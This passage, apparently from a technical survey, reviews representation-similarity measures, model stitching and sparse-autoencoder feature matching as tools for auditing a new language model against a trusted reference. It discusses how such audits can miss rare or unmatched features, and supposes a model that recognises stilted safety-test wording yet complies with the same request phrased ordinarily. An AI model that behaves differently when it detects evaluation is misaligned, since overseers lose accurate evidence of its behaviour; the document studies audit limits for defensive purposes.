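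Shi and colleagues dispute the negative half of this result. The threshold for a search over layers tends to follow the pair of layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the best-matching pair. If that dimension grows quickly with model size, the correction can erase a real trend. They tested this on four families of language models, measuring how consistently CKA with image models rose with size, on a scale from −1 (always fell) to 1 (always rose).

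| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The trends of debiased CKA and mutual nearest neighbours changed by at most 0.06 under either method. The figures for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA are rough because they cover only three model sizes each. The objection is still sound, and whether distances converge remains an open question.

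The trends are also sensitive to small choices. Without the usual clipping of extreme values, the CKA and neighbour trends in BLOOMZ both reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92. This matters less for an audit, because the auditor needs to know how much two given models agree rather than whether agreement grows with size.

Neighbour agreement between image and language models is also coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that it fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour is some other car for both models because there is little else to choose from. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues reply that part of the drop comes from the test becoming stricter, since matching on ten neighbours out of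 millions is a much finer test than matching on ten out of a thousand. They also compared four pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting weights, and agreement stayed almost flat as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) compares image models, layer by layer, with 21 text-generating models and two that produce representations for text search. Agreement between pictures and text appeared mainly in later layers and peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of an image model and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The last layers never gave the best match. About 100 principal components reproduced most of the agreement, although the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. Two models could therefore agree on neighbours and still differ in thousands of weaker directions.

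The correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with image models also depended on the quality of the text. It was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. After a model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59. An auditor who uses low-quality text may therefore underestimate how much two models share.

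### Why neighbours agree more than distances

Bangachev and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of representations. It assumes that every input has a short list of attributes, which is the same for all trained models. Each trained model represents these attributes as features with its own directions and strengths, plus some random error. Inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any good model, so models agree on which inputs are neighbours. The distances also depend on the strengths, which vary from model to model. In the earlier example of four reviews, doubling one strength lowered CKA but did not change any review's neighbours.

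To test the account, they compared 30 representations from text, image and mixed models in all 435 possible pairs. Agreement usually rose when they replaced the activations with the feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder, especially between models trained on different kinds of data. The exceptions were mostly pairs trained on the same kind of data, which are the pairs an auditor usually compares. Subtracting each model's average activation raised agreement in every pair.

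They also found that language models agree less on rare words. The shortfall was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so it doubled for words four times as rare. Errors from limited data normally follow this pattern, which held when they looked only at single-token words or at one part of speech. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones. If larger models behave the same way, two sound models will disagree most about rare subjects because each has seen few examples of them. A mismatch on an obscure topic is then weaker evidence of a fault than the same mismatch on a common one.

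The training method can also cause harmless disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The last step of such a network can undo any stretching of its representation. Under plain training, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size met the preset limits for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples. Real language models are far more complicated, but the experiment shows that two networks can do the same job and fail all of these tests.

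### From similar activations to similar behaviour

High agreement doesn't guarantee that one model can use the other's activations. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5, an older model whose encoder reads text in both directions. A small network learned to translate one model's activation for a question into the other model's, and was then used to pick the right one of 20 new questions. It succeeded 45% to 50% of the time for the three pairs without FLAN-T5, compared with 5% for guessing. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, it did no better than guessing.

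Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activation into the second model while it was generating text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question more than the other 19. From Qwen2 to Phi-3 this worked in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. The effect was loose; for example, an activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle. It never worked with Mistral as the receiving model, although the translation into Mistral had been at least as accurate. Thirty trials per pair are few, and the method of insertion may have caused the failures, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the models are incompatible. It does show that activations can match well without the transfer working.

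The same study gives an example of a misleading baseline. In the middle layers, CKA between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was about 0.01, but it was 0.81 between untrained copies with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few oversized activations in the trained models. The width effect probably explains much of the untrained copies' high score, since the test used only a few dozen words. Mutual nearest neighbours scored the trained models higher, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with about 0.05 for the untrained copies.

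### What to expect from two sound models

Two language models agree far more than a language model and an image model do, but the figure depends on the measure.

| Measure | Models | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10, 1,024 captions) | Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2 | about 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (up to 15 million items) | Pairs of the same kind, such as OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B | 0.35 to 0.62 | below 0.01 |
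| RSA among descriptions of similar objects | Six language models from several families | 0.94 to 0.98 | about 0 |
| Ordinary CKA (a few dozen words, middle layers) | Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral | 0.16 to 0.42 | high, but not measured for these pairs |

The first row comes from *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, the next two from *Back into Plato's Cave* and the last from Cárdenas Piepereit. A neighbour score of 0.5 is compatible with an RSA of 0.95 because small errors hardly change RSA's long ranking of distances, but they easily move an input from tenth place to twelfth, which takes it off the list of neighbours.

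On about 1,000 varied texts, an auditor can expect two sound language models to share roughly half of each input's ten nearest neighbours, so a score of 0.5 is normal. A score near 0.01 would most likely mean that the rows are misaligned. Ordinary CKA has no comparable figure because its chance level varies so much. Debiased CKA avoids that problem, but these studies don't establish its normal range between language models.

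A published range is only a rough guide, since the texts, the layers and k all affect the score. The auditor can get a better range by comparing several trusted models with each other under the same conditions. Wu and Che's panel of four reference models would give six pairs. If those pairs score between 0.45 and 0.55 and the new model scores 0.25 with all four references, it is unusual in some broad way, perhaps because of its architecture or the languages it learned. If it scores 0.5, its overall layout is normal, but it could still contain a rare feature that none of the others has. Shared neighbours also don't establish what the model's representations are about, an objection that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises against all scores based on covariance.

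## Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations, whereas a similarity score only compares the two sets of activations. The researcher runs a text through the first layers of one model, converts the activations with a simple map, and runs the last layers of the other model on them. If the combined model does about as well on a task as the second model does alone, the two representations are compatible for that task.

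The model that supplies the first layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the last layers is the receiver. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer in each model, and freeze both models so that their weights can't change.
2. Insert a stitch between the two layers. This is usually an affine map, which turns a sender activation h into hP + b, where P is a matrix and b is a constant offset.
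3. Fit P and b on a set of training inputs.
4. Run the stitched model on new inputs and compare its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, with the receiver's own.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty:

penalty = loss of B₂(S(A₁(x))) − loss of B₂(B₁(x))

Here A₁ is the sender's first part, S is the stitch, and B₁ and B₂ are the receiver's first and last parts. The penalty has the same units as task performance. A penalty of 3 percentage points means swapping in the sender's layers lowers accuracy by 3 points, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.9.

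An affine map can reorder, rotate, stretch or drop directions, but it can't combine information from different tokens. It still has many adjustable numbers, about 11.8 million for models of width 4,096 and 2,880, so a researcher has to check that the map isn't solving the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by stitching an untrained network with random weights into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. When they also trained the receiver's layers, a random sender could do as well as a trained one, so both models have to stay frozen.

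### Two ways to fit the map

In task-loss matching, the researcher trains the stitch on the task itself, adjusting P and b to minimise the average of

loss(B₂(S(A₁(x))), y)

where y is the right answer, such as the actual next token. Some researchers replace y with the receiver's own output for the same input.

In direct matching, the researcher ignores the task and tries to reproduce the receiver's activations, minimising the average of

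‖S(A₁(x)) − B₁(x)‖²

Fitting the stitching map P is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution. If Y is the sender's table of activations and X the receiver's, both with their column means subtracted, then P = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX, as long as there are enough varied inputs. The task is used only afterwards, to test the stitched model.

In the earlier example of four reviews, the reference model has activations (±1, ±1) for subject and tone, and the new model has (±2, ±1). With the new model as sender, the diagonal entries are 16 and 4 for YᵀY, and 8 and 4 for YᵀX. P therefore halves the activation in the first position and keeps the second unchanged, so the stitched activations equal the reference model's.

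Task-loss matching could give a very different map. Suppose the task is to tell praise from complaints, and the reference's last layers use only the second position. The first position could then take any value without affecting the loss, and a larger value in the second would lower the loss by making the model more confident. A map that sends praise of a film to (500, 100) would have a lower loss than the exact map, even though the reference never produces such an activation.

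### From image networks to a general tool

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 by joining pairs of image networks into what they called "Franken-CNNs". Some early layers of a network trained to recognise places also worked in a network trained to recognise objects.

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether good networks all learn similar representations. When two image networks differed only in their random starting weights, the first layers of one could replace those of the other, up to any depth, with at most 3 percentage points more error. Stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without them added at most 5 points. In one such pair, the added error never exceeded 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000.

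Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to tell animals from objects, and another with half of its labels replaced by random ones. When they stitched the first half of either network into a standard network, it worked as well as the layers it replaced. An auditor who stitches only at an early layer could therefore miss a serious difference in training.

They also count it as an advantage that stitching ignores useless features. Adding 1,000 random positions to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitch can drop them. However, a stitch can drop any feature the receiver doesn't need, including one that makes the new model dangerous.

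Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared task-loss matching with direct matching on three image networks. Task-loss matching kept at least 80% of the receiver's accuracy at every layer of one network, while direct matching failed badly at several layers. Task-loss training gave the most stable results when it started from the direct matching solution, since random starts sometimes got stuck. A poor stitch may therefore only mean that training did not find a good map.

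In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, though CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for their ordinary stitches of this kind of network. So a receiver can get activations that look quite different from its usual ones and still produce the right answers.

### Stitching language models

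Chen and colleagues stitched a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They used direct matching because task-loss training would have meant running and correcting the whole second half of the receiver at every step. They fitted a map in each direction at the same time, with a penalty if going there and back did not return the original activation. For activations a and b of the same token in the smaller and larger model, they minimised

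‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + ‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖²

where T↑ maps from the smaller model to the larger and T↓ maps back. They fitted the maps on 180,000 web texts and then measured how well the stitched models predicted the next token.

| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
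| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

The numbers are losses, and the percentages compare them with the loss of the receiver alone. For the large Gemma model, a rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from about 9% to 4%.

No stitched model beat the smaller model alone, so the smaller model limits the result in both directions. When it is the sender, the stitch can only rearrange what its first layers have computed and can't add what the larger model would have computed by that point. When it is the receiver, direct matching fits the stitch to reproduce the smaller model's activations, and the smaller model's last layers make the prediction, so the stitched model can't realistically do better than the smaller model's own loss. Bansal and colleagues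 could improve a weak network with better layers because they trained their stitches on the task.

A new model is often more capable than the reference, so an auditor should expect a noticeable rise in loss even if nothing is wrong. Round trips between the models raised the loss much less. Going from the smaller model to the larger and back raised it by less than 1% in all three pairs, while the opposite round trip raised it by between 1.4% and 13%.

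A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property of the text from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the smaller Pythia model and applied them to activations mapped down from the larger one. Averaged over eight yes-or-no tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder also transferred on most tasks, but did poorly at recognising programming and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same features fixed this, so the mapping had preserved the information, though not in quite the same form.

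The same maps can also carry over a whole dictionary of features, but less well. The share of variance the dictionary left unexplained rose from 11% to 39% for the GPT-2 pair and from 21% to 42% for Gemma. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning, which an auditor cares about most, tended to transfer either well or hardly at all.

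**Steering vectors.** Chen and colleagues also transferred directions that make a model answer in another language. They tested these directions on 163 English prompts with no instruction to answer in that language.

| Language | Gemma 9B, its own vector | Gemma 9B, vector from Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

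The percentages are the share of answers in the target language. The Greek result is an example of how a stitch can raise a false alarm. Both models have a direction that produces Greek, and Gemma 2B's own vector produced it in 85% of that model's answers, but the map failed to transfer the vector. Languages that are common on the web transferred better, so the map was probably trained on too little Greek. In French, the transferred vector did far better than the larger model's own vector, which suggests that the method for finding vectors is unreliable.

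Vectors for following instructions about an answer's format transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the web texts they used to fit the stitch lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. An auditor interested in refusals or flattery should therefore fit the stitch on chats too.

The models in each of these pairs came from the same family and shared a tokenizer and training data, which is probably the easiest case for stitching. There is less evidence across families. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) tested least-squares maps between five models by checking whether a mapped activation landed nearest to the right one of 32 inputs. It did 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. But picking one input out of 32 is much easier than predicting text, and the receiving model never ran on the mapped activations.

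Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, did run the receiver. They used a small trained network, instead of an affine map, to join a transformer from the Pythia series to RWKV, a recurrent model that reads text with a fixed-size memory. The two models had the same tokenizer, depth, width and original training text. With Pythia's first 5 layers and RWKV's last 27, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was not significantly different from RWKV's alone. No combination matched Pythia, the stronger model, and predictions became much worse on Wikipedia articles, which differed from the text used to fit the connection.

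Another problem is that different tokenizers could make the fit look better than it is. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the first sender token that ends at the same character or later. If the sender's token ends later, its activation already contains information about letters that the receiver has yet to predict.

### High scores for the wrong layers

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched every layer of 16 small image networks into every layer of the others. A layer could replace almost any earlier layer in the receiving network, even a distant one. The researchers had expected each layer to work well only with layers at a similar depth.

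One explanation is that late layers retain more detail about the picture than researchers had assumed. The other is that the stitch produces unnatural activations that happen to make the receiver give the right answers. Hernandez and colleagues compared the stitched activations with the receiver's normal ones. The gap was usually larger than with direct matching, but not by enough to show which explanation is right.

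Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for exploitation. They trained ten copies each of ResNet-18, a common image network, and a small vision transformer to sort pictures into ten classes. They then tested each method on two expectations: a layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same depth in another copy. The table shows how often each method met them.

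| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two copies, ResNet-18 | Two copies, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching (accuracy) | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching (distance) | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
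| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

Task-loss matching was the only method to fail the first check, and in the transformer it failed three times out of four. A layer can be stitched to itself perfectly by changing nothing, but training on the task moved the map away from that solution. The second check was hard for every method in the transformer, where guessing randomly among the 12 layers would be right 8.33% of the time.

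To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell the receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors separated activations produced by task-loss stitches from normal ones almost perfectly, although the stitched networks remained very accurate. This happened even in some cases where a layer was stitched to itself. Direct-matching stitches that performed well also produced normal-looking activations. High accuracy from a task-loss stitch is therefore weak evidence of similarity, but Balogh and Jelasity still consider low accuracy useful evidence of a difference if training went well.

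### Models that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found a more serious problem for auditors. They made pictures of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for every 0. They trained the receiver on digits with random colours, so it learned to use shape, and the sender on plain patches of colour with no digits. On the pictures in which each digit had its own colour, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

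The sender might still have passed on some shape information, so they removed the digits from the test as well, fitting and testing a stitch on plain colour patches with a receiver trained on greyscale digits. The stitch turned red into whatever the receiver classifies as a 0, and accuracy was 100%, compared with the receiver's usual 99% on real digits.

Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each digit, and added noise around each. These clusters also stitched into a digit classifier with no loss of accuracy. In a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object, similar clusters reached 100% accuracy at later layers, compared with the classifier's own 76% on photographs. A photograph classifier also stitched into a network that recognises birds by their songs, but only at the point just before the final step.

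Their explanation is that the sender only has to sort inputs into well-separated clusters. An affine map can then move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer, whatever the clusters have in common. Accuracy fell when they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap. They also stitched a network to itself so that it classified every 7 as an 8.

Suppose the auditor tests only two of the four reviews, the praise of a film and the complaint about a restaurant, and the new model represents only the subject, as 1 for a film and −1 for a restaurant. The reference's activations for these two reviews are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A map that copies the subject into both positions reproduces them exactly, so the stitch looks perfect even though the new model has no concept of tone. The mistake appears only with the other two reviews, where the stitched model treats praise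 of a restaurant as a complaint and a complaint about a film as praise.

In a real audit, the reference model might recognise dangerous requests by their content, while the new model recognises them by the stilted wording of typical safety tests. A stitch between the models could work well on those tests because the two cues occur together, but it would not reveal that the new model might comply with the same request in ordinary language. A successful stitch shows that the sender can separate the test inputs in the way the receiver requires, but not that both models use the same information to do it.

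The experiments used image classifiers, most with ten classes. A few clusters would not be enough to fake text prediction, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. But an auditor often cares about a narrow choice, such as whether the model refuses, and two clusters may be enough to fake that.

### Attempts to repair the method

Direct matching removes the incentive to produce strange activations. Balogh and Jelasity also tested it on damaged representations, much as Ding and colleagues had tested similarity scores by deleting components from BERT. The rank correlation between the direct-matching result and the lost accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 in six settings, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. Direct matching would also catch the stitch from plain colour patches, since the receiver's own activations for these patches contain no digit to reproduce. But if the cues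 occur together, as in the example of two reviews, direct matching gives the same misleading map.

It can also be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose functional latent alignment as a compromise. They fit the stitch so that the receiver's activations come out right at the stitched layer and at every later layer except the output, minimising the average over these layers of

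‖stitched activation − normal activation‖ / ‖normal activation‖

This gives more weight to errors that affect later computation. But in the paper's tests, it still made models that used different cues look similar, as did direct matching and both kinds of task-loss matching.

Their main proposal, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, changes the inputs used to fit the stitch. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activation in the sender as the real picture does. They fit the stitch on these artificial pictures, with the receiver's responses to them as targets, and test it on ordinary pictures. If both models rely on the same information, the receiver should also respond to the artificial picture as it does to the original. If not, the stitch learns the wrong targets and fails the test.

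In the example of two reviews, the sender's activations don't depend on tone, so they are the same for praise of a film and a complaint about one. If the artificial inputs include both, the reference's activations for them are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The best map then sets the tone to 0, and the stitched model can no longer distinguish praise from complaints.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on a network that had learned to classify pictures from a few coloured pixels that gave away the class. The network did little better than guessing on ordinary pictures, yet with standard stitching its later layers still seemed highly compatible with those of a normal network. With the artificial pictures, agreement between the stitched network and the normal one fell to chance. Agreement declined more gently when the other network differed from the normal one only in its random starting weights.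 The method also made the stitch much less able to exploit pixel cues that neither network had learned.

The method has only been tried on image classifiers. Text would be harder, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually like pixels. The method could also raise false alarms, since ordinary networks with the same training differ in which inputs they treat as equivalent. Athanasiadis and colleagues found higher agreement between networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. An auditor would therefore first need to establish the normal range of agreement among trusted models, as with similarity scores.

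Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, clarify how stitching relates to similarity scores. Let R be the receiver's own average squared error on the task, and E the average squared error that remains after the best linear map from the sender's activations to the receiver's. Let κ be the largest factor by which the receiver's last layers can magnify a change in their input. Then the error of the best stitched model is at most

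(√R + κ√E)²

If R is 0.04, E is 0.01 and κ is 1, the stitched error is at most 0.09. If κ is 10, the limit rises to 1.44, which is too high to be useful. Insulla and colleagues link E to kernel alignment, which CKA is based on, so close alignment guarantees a good stitch if κ is small. A good stitch doesn't guarantee close alignment, however. They also show that if only a linear step follows the stitch, the best stitched error depends on the sender alone. A task-loss stitch just before the output therefore measures the sender's quality rather than the models' similarity.

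### A rare feature and the direction of the stitch

The bound concerns average error, which can hide a rare feature. In the earlier example, the new model was a copy of the reference with one extra feature that fires on one input in 1,000. With the new model as sender, the stitch drops the feature and the penalty is zero. With the reference as sender, the stitch can't supply the feature, but the average loss barely changes. If the loss were 3 on ordinary inputs and 9 whenever the feature should have fired, the average would rise by only 0.2%, to 3.006. That is much smaller than the lowest penalty for any of Chen and colleagues' pairs, which was 8.3%.

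An auditor can learn more by using the reference as sender and checking the direct-matching error for each input. In the example, this error would be close to zero on most inputs and about 30 where the feature fires, so the auditor would know which texts to read. With two independently trained models, there would be errors on every input, so the contrast would be weaker and the auditor would still have to work out which concept was responsible. Researchers have therefore also used stitches to score how exclusive each feature is to one model.

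## Matching features found separately in each model

A more direct way to find out which concepts differ is to list each model's features and pair them up. The auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on each model, runs both models on the same texts, and records how strongly every feature fires on every token. If two features fire on the same tokens, they probably stand for the same concept. The usual measure is the correlation between their strengths f and g,

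r = average of (f − mean of f) × (g − mean of g) / (spread of f × spread of g)

where the spread is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if the strengths rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It depends only on when the features fire, so the models can differ in width and in the size of their activations.

This gives a table with a row for each feature in the new model and a column for each feature in the reference. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features give 268 million correlations. A made-up table with three features in each model can show how the pairing works.

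| New model | Reference: flattery | Reference: apologies | Reference: French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of the user | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Praise of the user's writing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Apologies | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The simplest rule matches each feature in the new model to the reference feature it correlates with most. Both of the new model's praise features then match the reference's flattery feature, and its apology feature matches the reference's apology feature. All three correlations are at least 0.7, so nothing looks new. The reference's French feature is left unmatched, but an auditor would notice this only by also searching for a match for each reference feature.

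The alternative is to match each feature only once. There are six ways to do this here, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the highest total without trying them all. It pairs praise of the user with flattery (0.9), apologies with apologies (0.7), and praise of the user's writing with French (0.1), for a total of 1.7. Praise of the user's writing now looks new because flattery is already matched.

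The better rule depends on why the new model has two praise features. If its autoencoder divided flattery more finely, one-to-one matching raises a false alarm. But if further training gave the model a special habit of praising people's writing, the best-partner rule hides it. A stricter rule pairs two features only if each is the other's best partner. In this example, it gives the same two good pairs as one-to-one matching and leaves the other features unpaired.

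### Matching single neurons

Researchers applied these rules to neurons before sparse autoencoders were available. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best partner in another network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. One-to-one matching sometimes gave much worse pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons for faces and another five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They also found that groups of neurons in different networks cover the same subspaces, but individual neurons divide those subspaces differently.

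*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to eight image models, including classifiers and image generators. It looked for neurons that were among each other's five best matches, and typically found about 50 shared concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons in language models with up to 30 billion parameters. These neurons are units inside the feedforward blocks, which process each token separately, not positions in the residual stream. The number of pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would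 be about a fifth as large. Untrained networks had few matches at any size.

The matched neurons were unusually specific. One picked JavaScript functions out of a mixed collection of code with a score of 0.98 out of 1, while an unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09. A match is therefore a good sign that a neuron has one clear meaning. But most neurons in a large model have no match, so the lack of one is hardly evidence of a new concept.

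### Matching features in language models

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers. Both models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same texts. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on each layer of both models, then used a million tokens to find the best match for each Pythia feature across all of Mamba's layers. They ran the same search on two controls.

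| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with a second set of autoencoders | 0.81 |

Single neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity, so autoencoder features make the two models much easier to match. Pythia's features fell 0.26 short of a perfect match with Mamba's, but they also fell 0.19 short when Pythia was compared with itself. Most of the apparent difference between the two architectures therefore comes from the autoencoders.

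The correlation also depends on the kind of concept. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with their partner, and the best-matched features mostly fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Features for complex themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features can respond to the same theme but fire most strongly on different examples. Features that scored below 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. An auditor who treats every feature below 0.7 as new would flag many complex concepts that both models have, probably including flattery or deception.

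Wang and colleagues get around this by comparing each feature's score in the other model with its score in a second copy of its own model. If a feature for flattery scores 0.50 in the other model but only 0.52 in the second copy, the low score is normal for that feature. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the difference was close to zero. An outside auditor will rarely have a second copy of a new model trained from another seed, but can train a second autoencoder on the copy they have.

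Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families so they could use pairs with the same tokenizer. They matched each feature with its best partner in the other model, then removed features that fire mainly on spaces or punctuation, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

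They then tested whether the surviving features are arranged similarly in both models by applying SVCCA to the features' directions instead of to activations. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. So features whose firing matches across the two models also tend to have similar relations to each other in both, at least among the fifth or so that survive.

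The remaining 80% are not all concepts that one model lacks. Even between a small Gemma model and its own fine-tuned version, only about half of the pairs survived. The quality of the autoencoders also had a large effect. With published autoencoders, many trained on billions of tokens, 20% to 30% of pairs survived, compared with only 2% to 4% for those that Lan and colleagues trained on 100 million tokens. An auditor who trains an autoencoder too briefly could conclude that two similar models have almost nothing in common.

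### An unchanged model with 92,000 "new" features

Before trusting a list of unmatched features, an auditor needs to know how many features fail to match when only the autoencoder's random seed differs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order.

Because the model is the same, they could compare directions instead of firing. Each feature has two directions, one that the autoencoder uses to detect it and one that it adds to rebuild the activation. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once for each kind. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

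Two dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries of 131,072 features shared only 30%, leaving about 92,000 features in each without a match. If an auditor used this rule to compare one such dictionary for Llama 3 8B with another for an exact copy of the model, about 92,000 of the copy's features would look new. If the copy also had 100 features that really were new, they would make up about one in 900 of the features that looked new.

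Reading descriptions of the features would not shorten the list of unmatched ones much, because many of them have a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Adding more dictionaries to the comparison shortens the list only slowly. With nine dictionaries trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

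### Why another study found far fewer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar one, and the average was about 75%. The same share of features should match in one further run, so this figure is comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 30%. A 75% match rate would leave about 4,100 false "new" features instead of 92,000.

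Several things differ between the two studies:

- **Matching rule.** Gerasimov and colleagues required a cosine similarity of 0.7 only for the direction that rebuilds the activation, while Paulo and Belrose also required it for the one that detects the feature. The choice between best partners and one-to-one matching mattered little in either study.
- **Dictionary size.** Paulo and Belrose's Llama dictionary was eight times larger, and they found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Size alone does not explain the gap, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary for GPT-2, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell from 8% to 5%. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6% to 47%.
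- **Model.** Llama 3 8B is far larger than GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose took its activations from a feedforward block instead of the residual stream. But a larger model need not be less stable, since features of Gemma-2 2B reappeared at least as reliably as GPT-2's in most of Gerasimov and colleagues' tests.

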